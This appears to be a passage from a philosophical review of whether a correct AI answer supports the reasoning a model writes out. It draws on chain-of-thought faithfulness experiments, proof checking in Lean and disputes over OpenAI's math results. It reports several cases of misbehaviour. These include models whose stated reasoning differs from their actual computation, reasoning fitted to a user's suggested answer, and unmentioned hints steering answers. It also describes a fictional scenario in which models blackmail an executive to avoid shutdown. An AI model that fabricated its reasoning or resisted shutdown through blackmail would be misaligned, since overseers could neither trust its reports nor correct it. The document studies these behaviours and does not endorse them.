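Boge doubts that a network is a scientific representation in the way a physicist's model is. In a pendulum model, one symbol stands for the pendulum's length and another for the strength of gravity. Researchers don't use a network's individual weights to stand for anything, although the network as a whole might represent something in a limited sense.

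But Boge thinks networks develop parts that play some of the roles that concepts play for people. He calls these parts functional concept proxies. Some are misleading, like Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. Others may respond to real features of the world that no human has a concept for. Boge calls this the "Actually Smart Hans Problem". In that case, a selective realist would be right to credit something inside the network but couldn't say what it was.

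Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that a standard network with little theory built in falls short of representing its subject when applied to a scientific problem. On one family of views, a model represents something when scientists have conventions for matching its parts to features of the world. For example, one number in a simple statistical model of a harvest might give the extra wheat for each extra centimetre of rain. A deep network has millions of numbers that interact in complicated ways, and scientists run it and read off the answer without conventions for matching those numbers to features of the world.

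On another family of views, a model represents something if scientists are justified in using the model to draw conclusions about it. Networks qualify more easily on these views, but Kieval thinks that if reading off an answer is enough, the word "represent" means very little. He proposes looking at how much theory the designers built in. AlphaFold 2's design, for example, favors distance estimates that follow the rule that the direct distance between two amino acids can't be longer than a detour through a third. Such constraints give scientists some reason to think that what the network learned is accurate, even if they can't read what it learned.

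Sullivan takes a more generous view, comparing networks to the highly simplified toy models that scientists often use, which represent their subjects without resembling them closely. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) also treats networks as highly idealised models.

Much of this disagreement is about what people can do with a network. Kieval asks whether scientists can use its parts to reason about proteins, while Rowbottom and his colleagues ask whether something in it corresponds to how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2's success could be good evidence of such a correspondence even if nobody ever learns to interpret the network. This kind of realism would disappoint a selective realist, because it would justify believing that the program is right about something without identifying a specific claim to believe.

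### Other answers from the same system

A system's past success supports its answers to other questions only if its reliability carries over to them. Freeborn explains in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* why a neural network's reliability may not carry over. Training rewards a network for getting each example right, which a patchwork of separate solutions can do as well as a single general rule, and training usually finds the patchwork first.

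Freeborn's main example is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 5 = 3. Researchers trained a network on some of the possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did no better than chance on the others, so it had only memorised answers. After much more training, its score on the unseen pairs rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers who examined the network found that it had begun to compute sums by combining rotations, a method that works for every pair.

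Before the change, the network was memorising, so a right answer to one pair was no evidence about any other. Afterwards, one method produced all the answers, so each right answer was evidence for the rest. The network's training answers were perfect both before and after, so they couldn't show whether it was memorising or using the method. Without a setting that penalised large weights, the network would have gone on memorising.

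Unlike clock arithmetic, most subjects don't follow a simple rule. A language model that answers questions about melting points and crystal structures may use some of the same internal mechanisms for both or entirely separate ones, and its text looks equally fluent either way.

### Reasoning the model writes out

When asked how it got a correct answer, a language model may give a wrong explanation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, as it added 36 and 59.

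Researchers found that the model ran two processes in parallel. One estimated the sum at somewhere near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

When the researchers asked how it had done this, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 95. Every step of this method, which children learn in school, is correct, but it isn't what the researchers saw inside the model. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, and separately learned to do arithmetic through trial and error on the answers.

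Their method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so it can't completely rule out that the model carries digits in the part the method misses. Other evidence suggests that language models don't add the way children do. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports that three other models store numbers as points on a spring-shaped curve called a helix, and add by combining two helices, somewhat like turning the hand of a clock.

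Claude's explanation came after its answer, so the explanation couldn't have produced the answer. A chain of thought can help produce one because the model writes it first and then reads it while composing the answer. Sometimes the written steps match the computation. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, researchers found the model internally computing the square root of 64, as its text implied.

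In another case, the model had to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and the user had suggested that the answer was 4. The model's written working derived the answer from a cosine of 0.8, but the researchers found that it had got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer by 5.

### Logical and causal dependence

An argument's conclusion depends logically on a step if the other steps don't establish the conclusion by themselves. A system's answer depends causally on a step if the system used the step to reach it, so that changing the step could have changed the answer.

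Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 is an example of logical dependence without causal dependence. Claude described the school method, which gives 85 instead of 95 if you forget to carry the 1. The explanation therefore needs that step, but as far as the researchers could tell, the model didn't use it to get its answer.

A model's answer can also depend causally on a remark that doesn't support it. Suppose a model that tends to name Sydney as the capital of Australia first writes, "Sydney is the largest city, but the largest city isn't always the capital," and then answers "Canberra". Without the remark it would have answered "Sydney", but the remark doesn't help establish that Canberra is the capital. The false remark "Sydney lost its status as capital in 1950" might have led to the same answer, so the right answer isn't evidence that such a remark is true.

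The two kinds of dependence are easier to match in physics. Bohr published his derivation for the helium lines, so anyone can check which assumptions it depends on. Nobody has to investigate Bohr's thinking, because the formula gives the same number whoever works it out.

A reader can check some of a language model's stated reasoning without knowing whether the model used it. Adding the digits and carrying the one proves that 36 + 59 is 95, even if the model found the answer another way. Whether the answer depended on the stated reasoning matters when that reasoning contains claims the reader can't check.

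Suppose the chemist's model writes that the new compound has a layered crystal structure, that compounds with this structure melt near 150°C, and that this one should too. The compound does melt at 150°C. If the model worked the figure out from the structure, the measurement supports the structure. But if it copied the figure from a similar compound in its training data and added the structure afterwards as a justification, the similar compound explains the success, whatever structure the new one has. The measurement might still slightly favour a layered structure if compounds with that structure do tend to melt near 150°C, but it would do so even if the model had never mentioned one.

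A model can also use a claim without writing it down. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude answered "Austin" without mentioning Texas. Anthropic's researchers found an internal representation of Texas, and when they replaced it with one of California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

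## Experiments on which reasoning steps an AI's answer depended on

Researchers test a model's written reasoning much as Anthropic tested Claude's unwritten step about Texas. They alter or delete a step in the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes.

### Changing the numbers in a step

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored individual reasoning steps in eleven models, mostly on maths problems. They cut the reasoning off just after a step, added the words "The final result is", and recorded the probability the model gave to the answer it had reached with its full reasoning. Then they shifted the numbers in the step up or down by 1, 2 or 3, or deleted the step if it had no numbers, and measured the probability again.

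They made this comparison under two conditions:

1. The earlier steps are intact. The change in probability is the step's necessity effect, which shows whether the model needed the step when it had the others.
2. The numbers in the earlier steps are altered too. The change is now the sufficiency effect, which shows whether the step can lead the model to the answer without their help.

The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

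score = ½ × (|necessity effect| + |sufficiency effect|)

Suppose a model has to find 20 per cent of half of 80. It writes "Half of 80 is 40" and then "20 per cent of 40 is 8". The table gives invented probabilities that the model answers 8, which are used to score the second step.

| | Second step intact | Second step altered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step intact | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
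| First step altered | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The score is (0.10 + 0.50)/2, or 0.30. The necessity effect is small because the model can work out 8 from the first step, so a test of necessity alone would have missed most of the second step's influence.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has almost no causal effect on the answer. They report how many steps score 0.005 or less, which means that altering the step shifts the probability of the answer by at most half a percentage point on average. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored this low, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6. Qwen3.6-35B has 35 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and Kimi-K2.6 has about a trillion.

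Many of the low-scoring steps look like serious work, and most are calculations. In one example, a model calculated that the side of an octagon was about 4.14 inches, wrote that it would compute the figure more accurately, and got 4.14 again. Every step of this check scored below 0.005.

Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy of Nemotron3-Super-120B, whereas deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 solutions shortened in this way. Its average reasoning on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, or by a third, and its accuracy stayed at 88 per cent. (The paper's text gives the reduction as 66 per cent, but that is roughly the share that remained.)

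This is good evidence that the models wrote more than they needed, but the score is less reliable for any single step. Because the researchers cut the reasoning off after each step, they can miss a step that only matters later. If the third of forty steps sets up an equation, the model may have almost no chance of giving the right answer at that point, whether or not the equation is correct. Both effects will then be close to zero, even if everything afterwards relies on the equation. This may be one reason later steps score higher on average.

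### Letting the model continue

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved correctly, changed one step of each solution, deleted everything after that step and had the model finish from there. The model could return to the right answer without comment, point out the mistake and correct it, or follow the altered step to a wrong answer.

The altered step led to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and in 40.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy was 86.5 per cent on GSM8K and 57.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, so it seemed to rely more on its written reasoning when the problems were harder for it.

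But Jia and Mu had altered the two sets differently. On GSM8K they changed numbers or arithmetic signs, while on BIG-Bench Hard they changed the argument, for example by confidently asserting a wrong answer or ruling out the right one. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of the kind of alteration, they also changed the argument on GSM8K and numbers on the hard arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard.

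| Alteration | Wrong answers on easy arithmetic | Wrong answers on hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Argument | 6.5% | 18.6% |

The model followed the altered step more often on harder problems, with either kind of alteration. Jia and Mu attribute 98.8 per cent of the variation their statistical model explains to difficulty and 0.8 per cent to the kind of alteration. That seems to understate the effect of the kind of alteration, since on the hard problems changing numbers misled the model more than three times as often as changing the argument. But on hard logic and counting tasks, changing numbers was slightly less effective than changing the argument, probably because the numbers were often irrelevant. A step seems to matter most when the problem is hard and the alteration affects something the solution uses.

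The figure of 40.9 per cent is also probably too high. Two people checked a random sample from BIG-Bench Hard and found that the model had followed the altered step in 24 per cent of cases, while the automatic labels put it at 44 per cent. The software had marked some correct answers as wrong when the answers were words or letters. The checkers found no such errors in the GSM8K sample, so the difference between easy and hard problems remains. They did not check the 64.5 per cent figure, but the problems behind it have whole-number answers, which software can mark more reliably.

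All these results come from small models. Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar pattern, with 12.4 per cent on GSM8K and 65.5 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard. The figures were only 5.1 and 16.8 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning. That model may have been better at catching mistakes.

A model may recover from an altered step even if its answer depended on the original one. Similarly, a student may correct a wrong digit in her notes, although she would have relied on the notes if they had been right. This is like Lyons's point about the footballer and the substitute. Still, if the model would have reached the right answer whatever the step contained, that answer is weak evidence that the step is correct.

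### Replacing internal activity

Editing a reasoning step changes the text the model reads as it continues, so the edit may change the answer even if the model's original computation didn't depend on that step. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) changed the model's internal activity and left the text as it was.

They gave Qwen3 models lists of facts about made-up names. For example, a prompt might state that Dax's teacher is Wug, that Wug's neighbour is Blick and that Fep's neighbour is Toma, and ask for the neighbour of Dax's teacher. The model writes "Wug" as its first step and answers "Blick". The experiment then has three stages:

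1. Run the model on a changed prompt in which Dax's teacher is Fep, and save its internal activity at the point where it writes "Fep".
2. Run the original prompt again, and substitute the saved activity at the point where the model writes "Wug". The visible text still says "Wug".
3. Let the model finish. If it used this step to find the answer, it should now say "Toma".

Checking for a predicted answer is a stricter test than checking whether the answer changes, because any damage to the model might change its answer. With Qwen3-4B, the substitution produced the predicted answer for 76.9 per cent of the steps, compared with 11.3 per cent when the researchers put the same activity at a random place in the text. Editing the written name produced the predicted answer for 88.2 per cent.

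Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text exaggerates how much a model depends on its stated steps, especially on easy problems. On the shortest problems, with only two lookups, the methods differed by 20 percentage points. Part of this difference may come from the substitution method, which fails fairly often even when the model has to use the altered fact. When they used it on the relevant fact in the prompt, before the model had written anything, they got the predicted answer in only 83 per cent of cases.

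By either method, Qwen3-4B's answers depended on most of its stated steps, whereas Zhao and colleagues found a large share of decorative steps. The tasks explain much of the difference. Qwen3-4B could not have learned facts about invented names in training, and the prompt required exactly one step for each lookup, so the model had little opportunity to repeat or check steps.

Both models in this experiment are very small. The smaller one, Qwen3-1.7B, depended less on its steps, and the rate fell from 68 per cent on problems with two lookups to 30 per cent on problems with six. Jia and Mu found the opposite for harder problems. A weak model may lose track of a long chain, so its answer no longer follows from what it wrote.

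Similar internal activity is not enough to show that an answer depended on that activity. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the internal activity of five small models when they answered directly and when they reasoned first. They broke the activity into features, patterns that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Removing the features common to both reduced the probability of the answer, while removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect. But high overlap barely predicted a large effect. Among cases with above-average overlap, 54 per cent had an above-average effect, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance.

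### Answers fixed before the reasoning

A model may be able to answer before it writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for this in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered two-choice questions, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity just before the reasoning began.

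Given one question that the model went on to answer "yes" and one that it answered "no", the probe correctly identified which was which more than 90 per cent of the time on most tasks. On logic puzzles, the rates fell to between 69 and 88 per cent. Written reasoning also improved the models' accuracy most on those puzzles, so the models were probably still working out the answer as they wrote.

An answer can be predictable without being fixed in advance, just as a teacher can often predict what a good student will write. Cox and colleagues therefore pushed the models' internal activity towards the opposite answer. This often changed the answer, and sometimes the reasoning changed to support it. One model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a false sentence about him was plausible. But the researchers kept pushing until the model had answered, so they may have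 influenced the choice of answer directly instead of changing a decision made in advance.

They also compared removing the reasoning with replacing it with misleading reasoning, using questions about anachronisms, such as a soldier with an iPhone at Iwo Jima. Putting an ellipsis in place of the reasoning changed between 2 and 14 per cent of the answers, depending on the model, while misleading reasoning changed between 52 and 78 per cent. The models could usually reach the same answer without the reasoning but often followed bad reasoning when they had it, so removing the text doesn't test whether it can sway an answer.

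These results may not hold for models trained to reason at length. When Cox and colleagues tried GPT-OSS 20B, a model of this kind, the probe was much less accurate on every task except anachronisms. Pushing the model's internal activity towards the other answer had hardly more effect than a random push.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test that relies mostly on recall, a probe could often read the final answer from the models' internal activity long before it was clear from the text. For 215 of 522 questions, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's answer was at least 90 per cent from the start of the reasoning to the end. In one case the model wrote that it needed to recall a term and went through the four options three times,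 but the probe's confidence did not change.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started close to chance and rose gradually as DeepSeek-R1 wrote. So the same model can use its written reasoning to reach an answer on a hard question, though it can also write reasoning that its answer doesn't need on an easy one. Phrases that suggest a change of mind were about twice as common, per step, in reasoning where the probe was not confident throughout as in reasoning where it was, so they are often more than a habit of style.

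Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that a model's preferred answer often settles in a single step, well before the reasoning ends, and that later steps then leave its probability unchanged. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55 per cent with little loss of accuracy.

The same thing can happen when a model chooses an action. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, predicted whether a model would use a software tool, sometimes before it had written a word. Changing the model's internal activity reversed the decision in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and test. The written reasoning often justified the new decision.

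### What a low score can mean

If altering a step doesn't change the answer, the model may not have used the step, or it may have been able to answer from the start. It may also have used the step but had other steps that led to the same answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) notes that if a model has k independent routes to an answer, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them. A model that works out a sum in two ways could therefore get a low score for every step, even if it used both.

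Tests that delete one step at a time are hard to interpret. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), researchers deleted single steps from solutions to MATH problems and had a judge find the answer from what remained. For all four models tested and at every difficulty level, deleting a step left the judge's answer unchanged for more than 90 per cent of the steps. This shows that the written solutions contained a lot of repetition, but it doesn't show that the models had ignored nine steps in ten.

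Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, removed steps in groups instead, using five models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. They first tried to rule out the other explanations by keeping only problems that a model usually got wrong without reasoning, so it couldn't have had the answer from the start. They also deleted any sentence that gave the answer away and ignored everything after the point where the model could already answer correctly.

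They then removed steps until they could remove no more without losing the correct answer. On average, between 18 and 31 per cent of the steps remained, so these models needed some of their reasoning but could do without most of the steps. Removing steps in a random order left almost as few, which suggests there may often be several small sets of steps, any one of which would be enough. If so, there is no single list of the steps the answer needed.

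The important steps are also hard to pick out by reading. When Nikankin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify steps as removable or not, it was right at most 60 per cent of the time, even when given the full reasoning. A probe of the original model's internal activity was right about 80 per cent of the time.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, had models rewrite their reasoning many times from a chosen sentence onwards, and found that the models often restored a deleted idea later. They therefore measured a sentence's effect using only the versions in which its content never returned. *Thought Anchors* (2025) had used a simpler form of this resampling, along with a test that stops later text from drawing on a chosen sentence.

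Macar and colleagues applied their method to a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The models often wrote that they had to survive, but removing such sentences had almost no effect on whether they chose blackmail. This stated motive therefore seems to have contributed little to the decision. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove and had a larger effect.

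In the same scenario, sentences that the researchers wrote and inserted into the reasoning had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had a much larger effect. Artificial edits can therefore understate a step's influence, the opposite of what Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane concluded. Both conclusions could be right, because a different made-up name fits easily into a list of lookups, while a model may ignore a sentence that doesn't fit its argument.

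An answer can depend on both the written steps and something they leave out. In another of their experiments, Macar and colleagues told a 14-billion-parameter model that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They selected cases where the model gave that answer without mentioning the professor, then copied its reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more of the reasoning they copied, the more often the model gave the professor's answer. The hint had slanted the reasoning, which then influenced the answer.

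Model size has no simple effect on how much an answer depends on the reasoning steps. Zhao and colleagues found fewer decorative steps in larger models, but Boppana and colleagues could read the answer earlier in the reasoning of larger ones, at least on MMLU. A larger model can answer more questions without reasoning, so researchers may need to test it on harder questions before its steps matter. Tests that change a model's internal activity require full access to it, which outside researchers rarely have for the leading commercial systems.

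### Removing, replacing and weakening

Deleting a step resembles applying Psillos's first condition, where we check whether a prediction still follows from the other hypotheses. If someone removes a premise that a physicist's derivation needs, the prediction no longer follows, but a language model may supply the missing premise itself and reach the same answer. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence that the original answer didn't depend on the step than an unchanged prediction would be in physics.

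Altering a number or a name is closer to Psillos's second condition, which concerns whether another hypothesis could replace the original without loss. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on the original content. If the answer changes, the model can use that content, although a clumsy alteration might just have disrupted its reasoning. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's test is the best of these at ruling out such disruption, because it includes a prediction of the new answer.

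None of these experiments applies Vickers's test of whether a weaker claim would have been enough. That matters little when a step contains just one name or number, but ordinary reasoning steps often contain more than the answer needs. If altering a whole sentence changes the answer, the experiment shows that some part of the sentence mattered, but not which part.

The chemist could try all three on the claim that the new compound has a layered crystal structure. The chemist would first check whether the model answers 150°C when it isn't allowed to reason. If it doesn't, the chemist can delete the claim, or replace "layered" with "cubic", and have the model finish its reasoning many times. If "cubic" usually leads to a different melting point, the chemist can replace the original claim with the weaker one that the compound resembles others that melt near 150°C. If the model still answers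 150°C, its answer depended on the resemblance but not the layers, and the correct melting point gives little support to what it wrote about the crystal structure.

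## What a correct answer or accepted proof leaves unsupported

If altering a step changes a model's answer, the answer depended on that step, but the step can still be wrong. The error may not matter to the question, or a second error may cancel it, as happened with Laplace's first figure for the speed of sound.

### Right answers from faulty steps

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines how a small language model, Qwen3-4B, solved maths problems, mostly from competitions, after training that rewarded only correct final answers. The paper reports 131 faults in solutions that ended with the right answer.

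| Fault | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a condition | The model divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, but x turns out to be 2 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | It reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | It finds that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| "Miracle step" | After some confused working, it suddenly writes the correct x = 1003 | 21 |
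| Lucky assumption | It assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the triangle with the largest area is | 18 |
| Harmless error | It finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks only for the size of x | 15 |

In 73 of these cases (skipped conditions, generalisations and lucky assumptions), the model relied on a true claim without arguing for it. A correct answer can support such a claim. If the model finds the right area by assuming that a triangle is equilateral, and other triangles would have given other areas, the answer is evidence that the triangle is equilateral. Scientists likewise guess hypotheses and test them afterwards.

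The harmless error is different because x = −5 is false. But it entails that the absolute value of x is 5, which is all that was needed to answer the question. By Vickers's test, the right answer supports only this weaker claim, not the claim that x is negative.

Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but no weaker, true version of the method explains why it worked. Crossing out the 3s in 13/34 also gives 1/4, but 13/34 is about 0.38. Trying the method on a second problem will usually expose this kind of luck.

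In a miracle step, a guess or a memory fills a gap in the argument. Mang and colleagues had the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83 per cent of the problems with miracle steps and 63 per cent of those with other faults. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include it about 6 per cent of the time. So the model often had access to the answer without written working, and the researchers think memorization is a likely reason. They found only 21 miracle steps, so the difference between 83 and 63 per cent is less certain.

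In one solution, a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning. The problem was to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. The model tried two wrong pairs, then wrote down the right one without deriving it and tested it for a single number. It then tried to show that there were no other solutions, but made a mistake in the calculation. Taken literally, the calculation implied that the model's own answer fails, yet the model concluded that its answer was the only solution.

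Stronger models made such mistakes less often. Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems on which Qwen3-4B had used faulty reasoning for every correct answer. GPT-5's reasoning was faulty in 4 of its 29 correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 8 of 27 and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary problems or current models, because the researchers selected problems likely to produce this fault and the models date from 2025.

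Knowing the correct answer doesn't help models much in finding faulty steps. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, had four models check step-by-step solutions for errors with and without the correct answer. o4-mini judged 81 per cent of the steps correctly either way, and 11 of 12 comparisons across the four models showed no significant difference. Checking a step by itself may help more. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, found that models often reject an inference in isolation after making the same inference in a proof.

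More recent models also reach right answers through false claims. In *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026) asked five models whether pairs of programs always give the same results. In one pair, both programs calculate a row of pixels and reset two numbers, x and y, to zero between pixels, one program at the end of each pixel and the other at the start of the next.

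Anthropic's Opus-5.5 correctly answered that the programs are equivalent, but it also wrote, incorrectly, that x and y are the same in both programs each time they return to the top of the main loop. At that point the first program has already reset x and y and the second hasn't, so in one run x and y are 0 and 0 in the first program and 5 and 0 in the second. The argument needs only the weaker claim that x and y match once both programs have reset them, which is true. Like Bohr's claim about orbits, Opus's claim is false but contains a true claim that was enough to reach the correct result.

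### What a proof assistant certifies

Wang and colleagues had to reconstruct a run of the two programs by hand to expose this mistake. A proof assistant automates such checks. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, people write a theorem and its proof as code, and a program called the kernel checks that the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms. A command then lists every axiom the proof relied on. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, a finished proof should need at most three standard axioms, one of which is the axiom of choice. If part of the proof is missing, the list has an extra entry.

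Lean's list of the axioms a proof used is close to what selective realists want, an automatic record of what a result depended on. But the list may include more than the theorem needs. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives the example of a one-line theorem about even numbers. Its proof relied on two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in Lean 4.36.0, although nobody had changed the file. The newer version proved a background fact differently, using the axiom of choice. Psillos's test would count the axiom as dispensable here, even though the newer proof used it.

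The list also omits assumptions in the theorem itself. In an example from the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), a Lean user proved that if 1 = 2, then 3 = 4. The proof is valid, and Lean listed no axioms for it. This theorem is obviously useless, but in a research paper it may take an expert to notice that a theorem's conditions can never hold.

Lean also cannot determine whether a formal statement means what its author intended. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all "natural numbers", but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement would be false. This mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is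 more dangerous, because Lean will still accept the proof.

Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom used AI to prove in Lean that every finite simple group belongs to a known list. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including definitions of the sporadic groups, a few exceptional members of the list. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence for them was that the proof had succeeded.

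This is credit by dependence, because if a definition described the wrong group, the right group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and the proof would have failed. The proof is weaker evidence against mistakes that add extra groups to the list, since the theorem might still be provable with them included.

A formal proof can cover less than the paper it accompanies. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. Among 290 theorems with code, the Xena Project counted about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Lean certifies that corollary, but human readers still need to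 check the argument for the full conjecture.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, a day after releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. An error lowers the credibility of other papers in the same two ways that a success raises it. The two papers that depended on the construction lost their support, while papers that didn't use it became only slightly less credible, because the model that wrote them had made a mistake elsewhere.

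Even careful people overstate what their formal proofs show. Artificial Wasteland, a small website, tested the 26 Lean files behind its pages after reading the Xena Project's advice. Six kernels accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

### Assumptions in accepted proofs

A proof can also pass a checker when the model that wrote it left most of the proving to another program. Wang and colleagues asked their five models to prove the equivalence of 200 pairs of programs in a format that a computer could check. The models could state any claim as an explicit assumption without proving it, and an automatic solver then tried to verify it. The checker accepted a proof if its steps were valid, its assumptions were true and together they established the equivalence.

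The table gives the results for first attempts. The last column shows how much of the two programs the models' accepted proofs covered by assumption.

| Model | Correctly predicted both programs' outputs | Answered "equivalent" | Proof accepted | Covered by assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 99.5% | 100% | 94% | 16% |
| Opus-5.5 | 94.5% | 91% | 54.5% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 63.5% | 86.5% | 53% | 77% |
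| GPT-6-Luna | 78% | 78.5% | 40.5% | 94% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.5% | 97% | 40% | 94% |

All 200 pairs of programs were equivalent, so a model that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100 per cent. Right answers are therefore weak evidence that a model understood the programs. In 377 of 1,000 attempts, a model gave the right answer but failed to produce an acceptable proof.

Of Luna's 81 accepted proofs, 38 derived nothing about any statement in the programs and left everything to the solver. The contrast with Sol remained after both models received feedback and revised their work. On the 146 tasks where both ended with accepted proofs, 93 of Sol's proofs and two of Luna's were without assumptions.

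The equivalence of the programs is equally well supported in both cases, because the solver verified whatever the model assumed. But Luna's success is mainly evidence that the solver is reliable, so it gives little reason to trust Luna's assumptions when no solver has checked them.

The models were fairly good at checking such claims themselves, but not good enough to replace the solver. When Wang and colleagues showed them individual claims from their own proofs, the models wrongly accepted 27 of the 411 that the solver had refuted. Of the 542 first attempts whose assumptions were all true, 32 still contained a false link between claims in the proof.

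Mathematicians make assumptions like Luna's whenever they write "it is well known that". No solver checks these assumptions in an ordinary paper, so the reader has to know the result or look it up.

### Citations, history and novelty

A paper's background claims often have nothing to do with whether its theorem is true. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten mathematical results by its Astra model and said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper credit. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of many dimensions, using an argument from a 2016 paper. The other found a group without a property called soficity by combining ideas from 2016 and 2019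 papers. Mathematicians complained about the credit, not the correctness of the proofs, and OpenAI later changed its announcement.

A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* had also found very similar ideas in the literature that were not credited in an earlier OpenAI result. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) explains that the model had found answers already on the internet.

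A proof's correctness is no evidence that the proof is new, since it would be just as valid if someone had published it in 2016. Correctness may even be slight evidence against novelty, because a model is more likely to solve a problem if the solution is in its training data.

It also matters who made each claim, because a model's success with proofs gives us no reason to trust its maker's publicity. Weil made the claim about GPT-5, and the claim about a decade without progress appeared in a press release. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio thought that OpenAI's own mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work in the paper itself.

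A citation is sometimes a working posit, meaning that the proof depends on it. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) examines First Proof, a test in which mathematicians graded full proofs answering questions they had written, and discusses models that invent papers. If a proof relies on a theorem from an invented paper, it has a gap, and everything after that point may be unsupported. An invented citation that only identifies who studied the problem first doesn't affect the proof.

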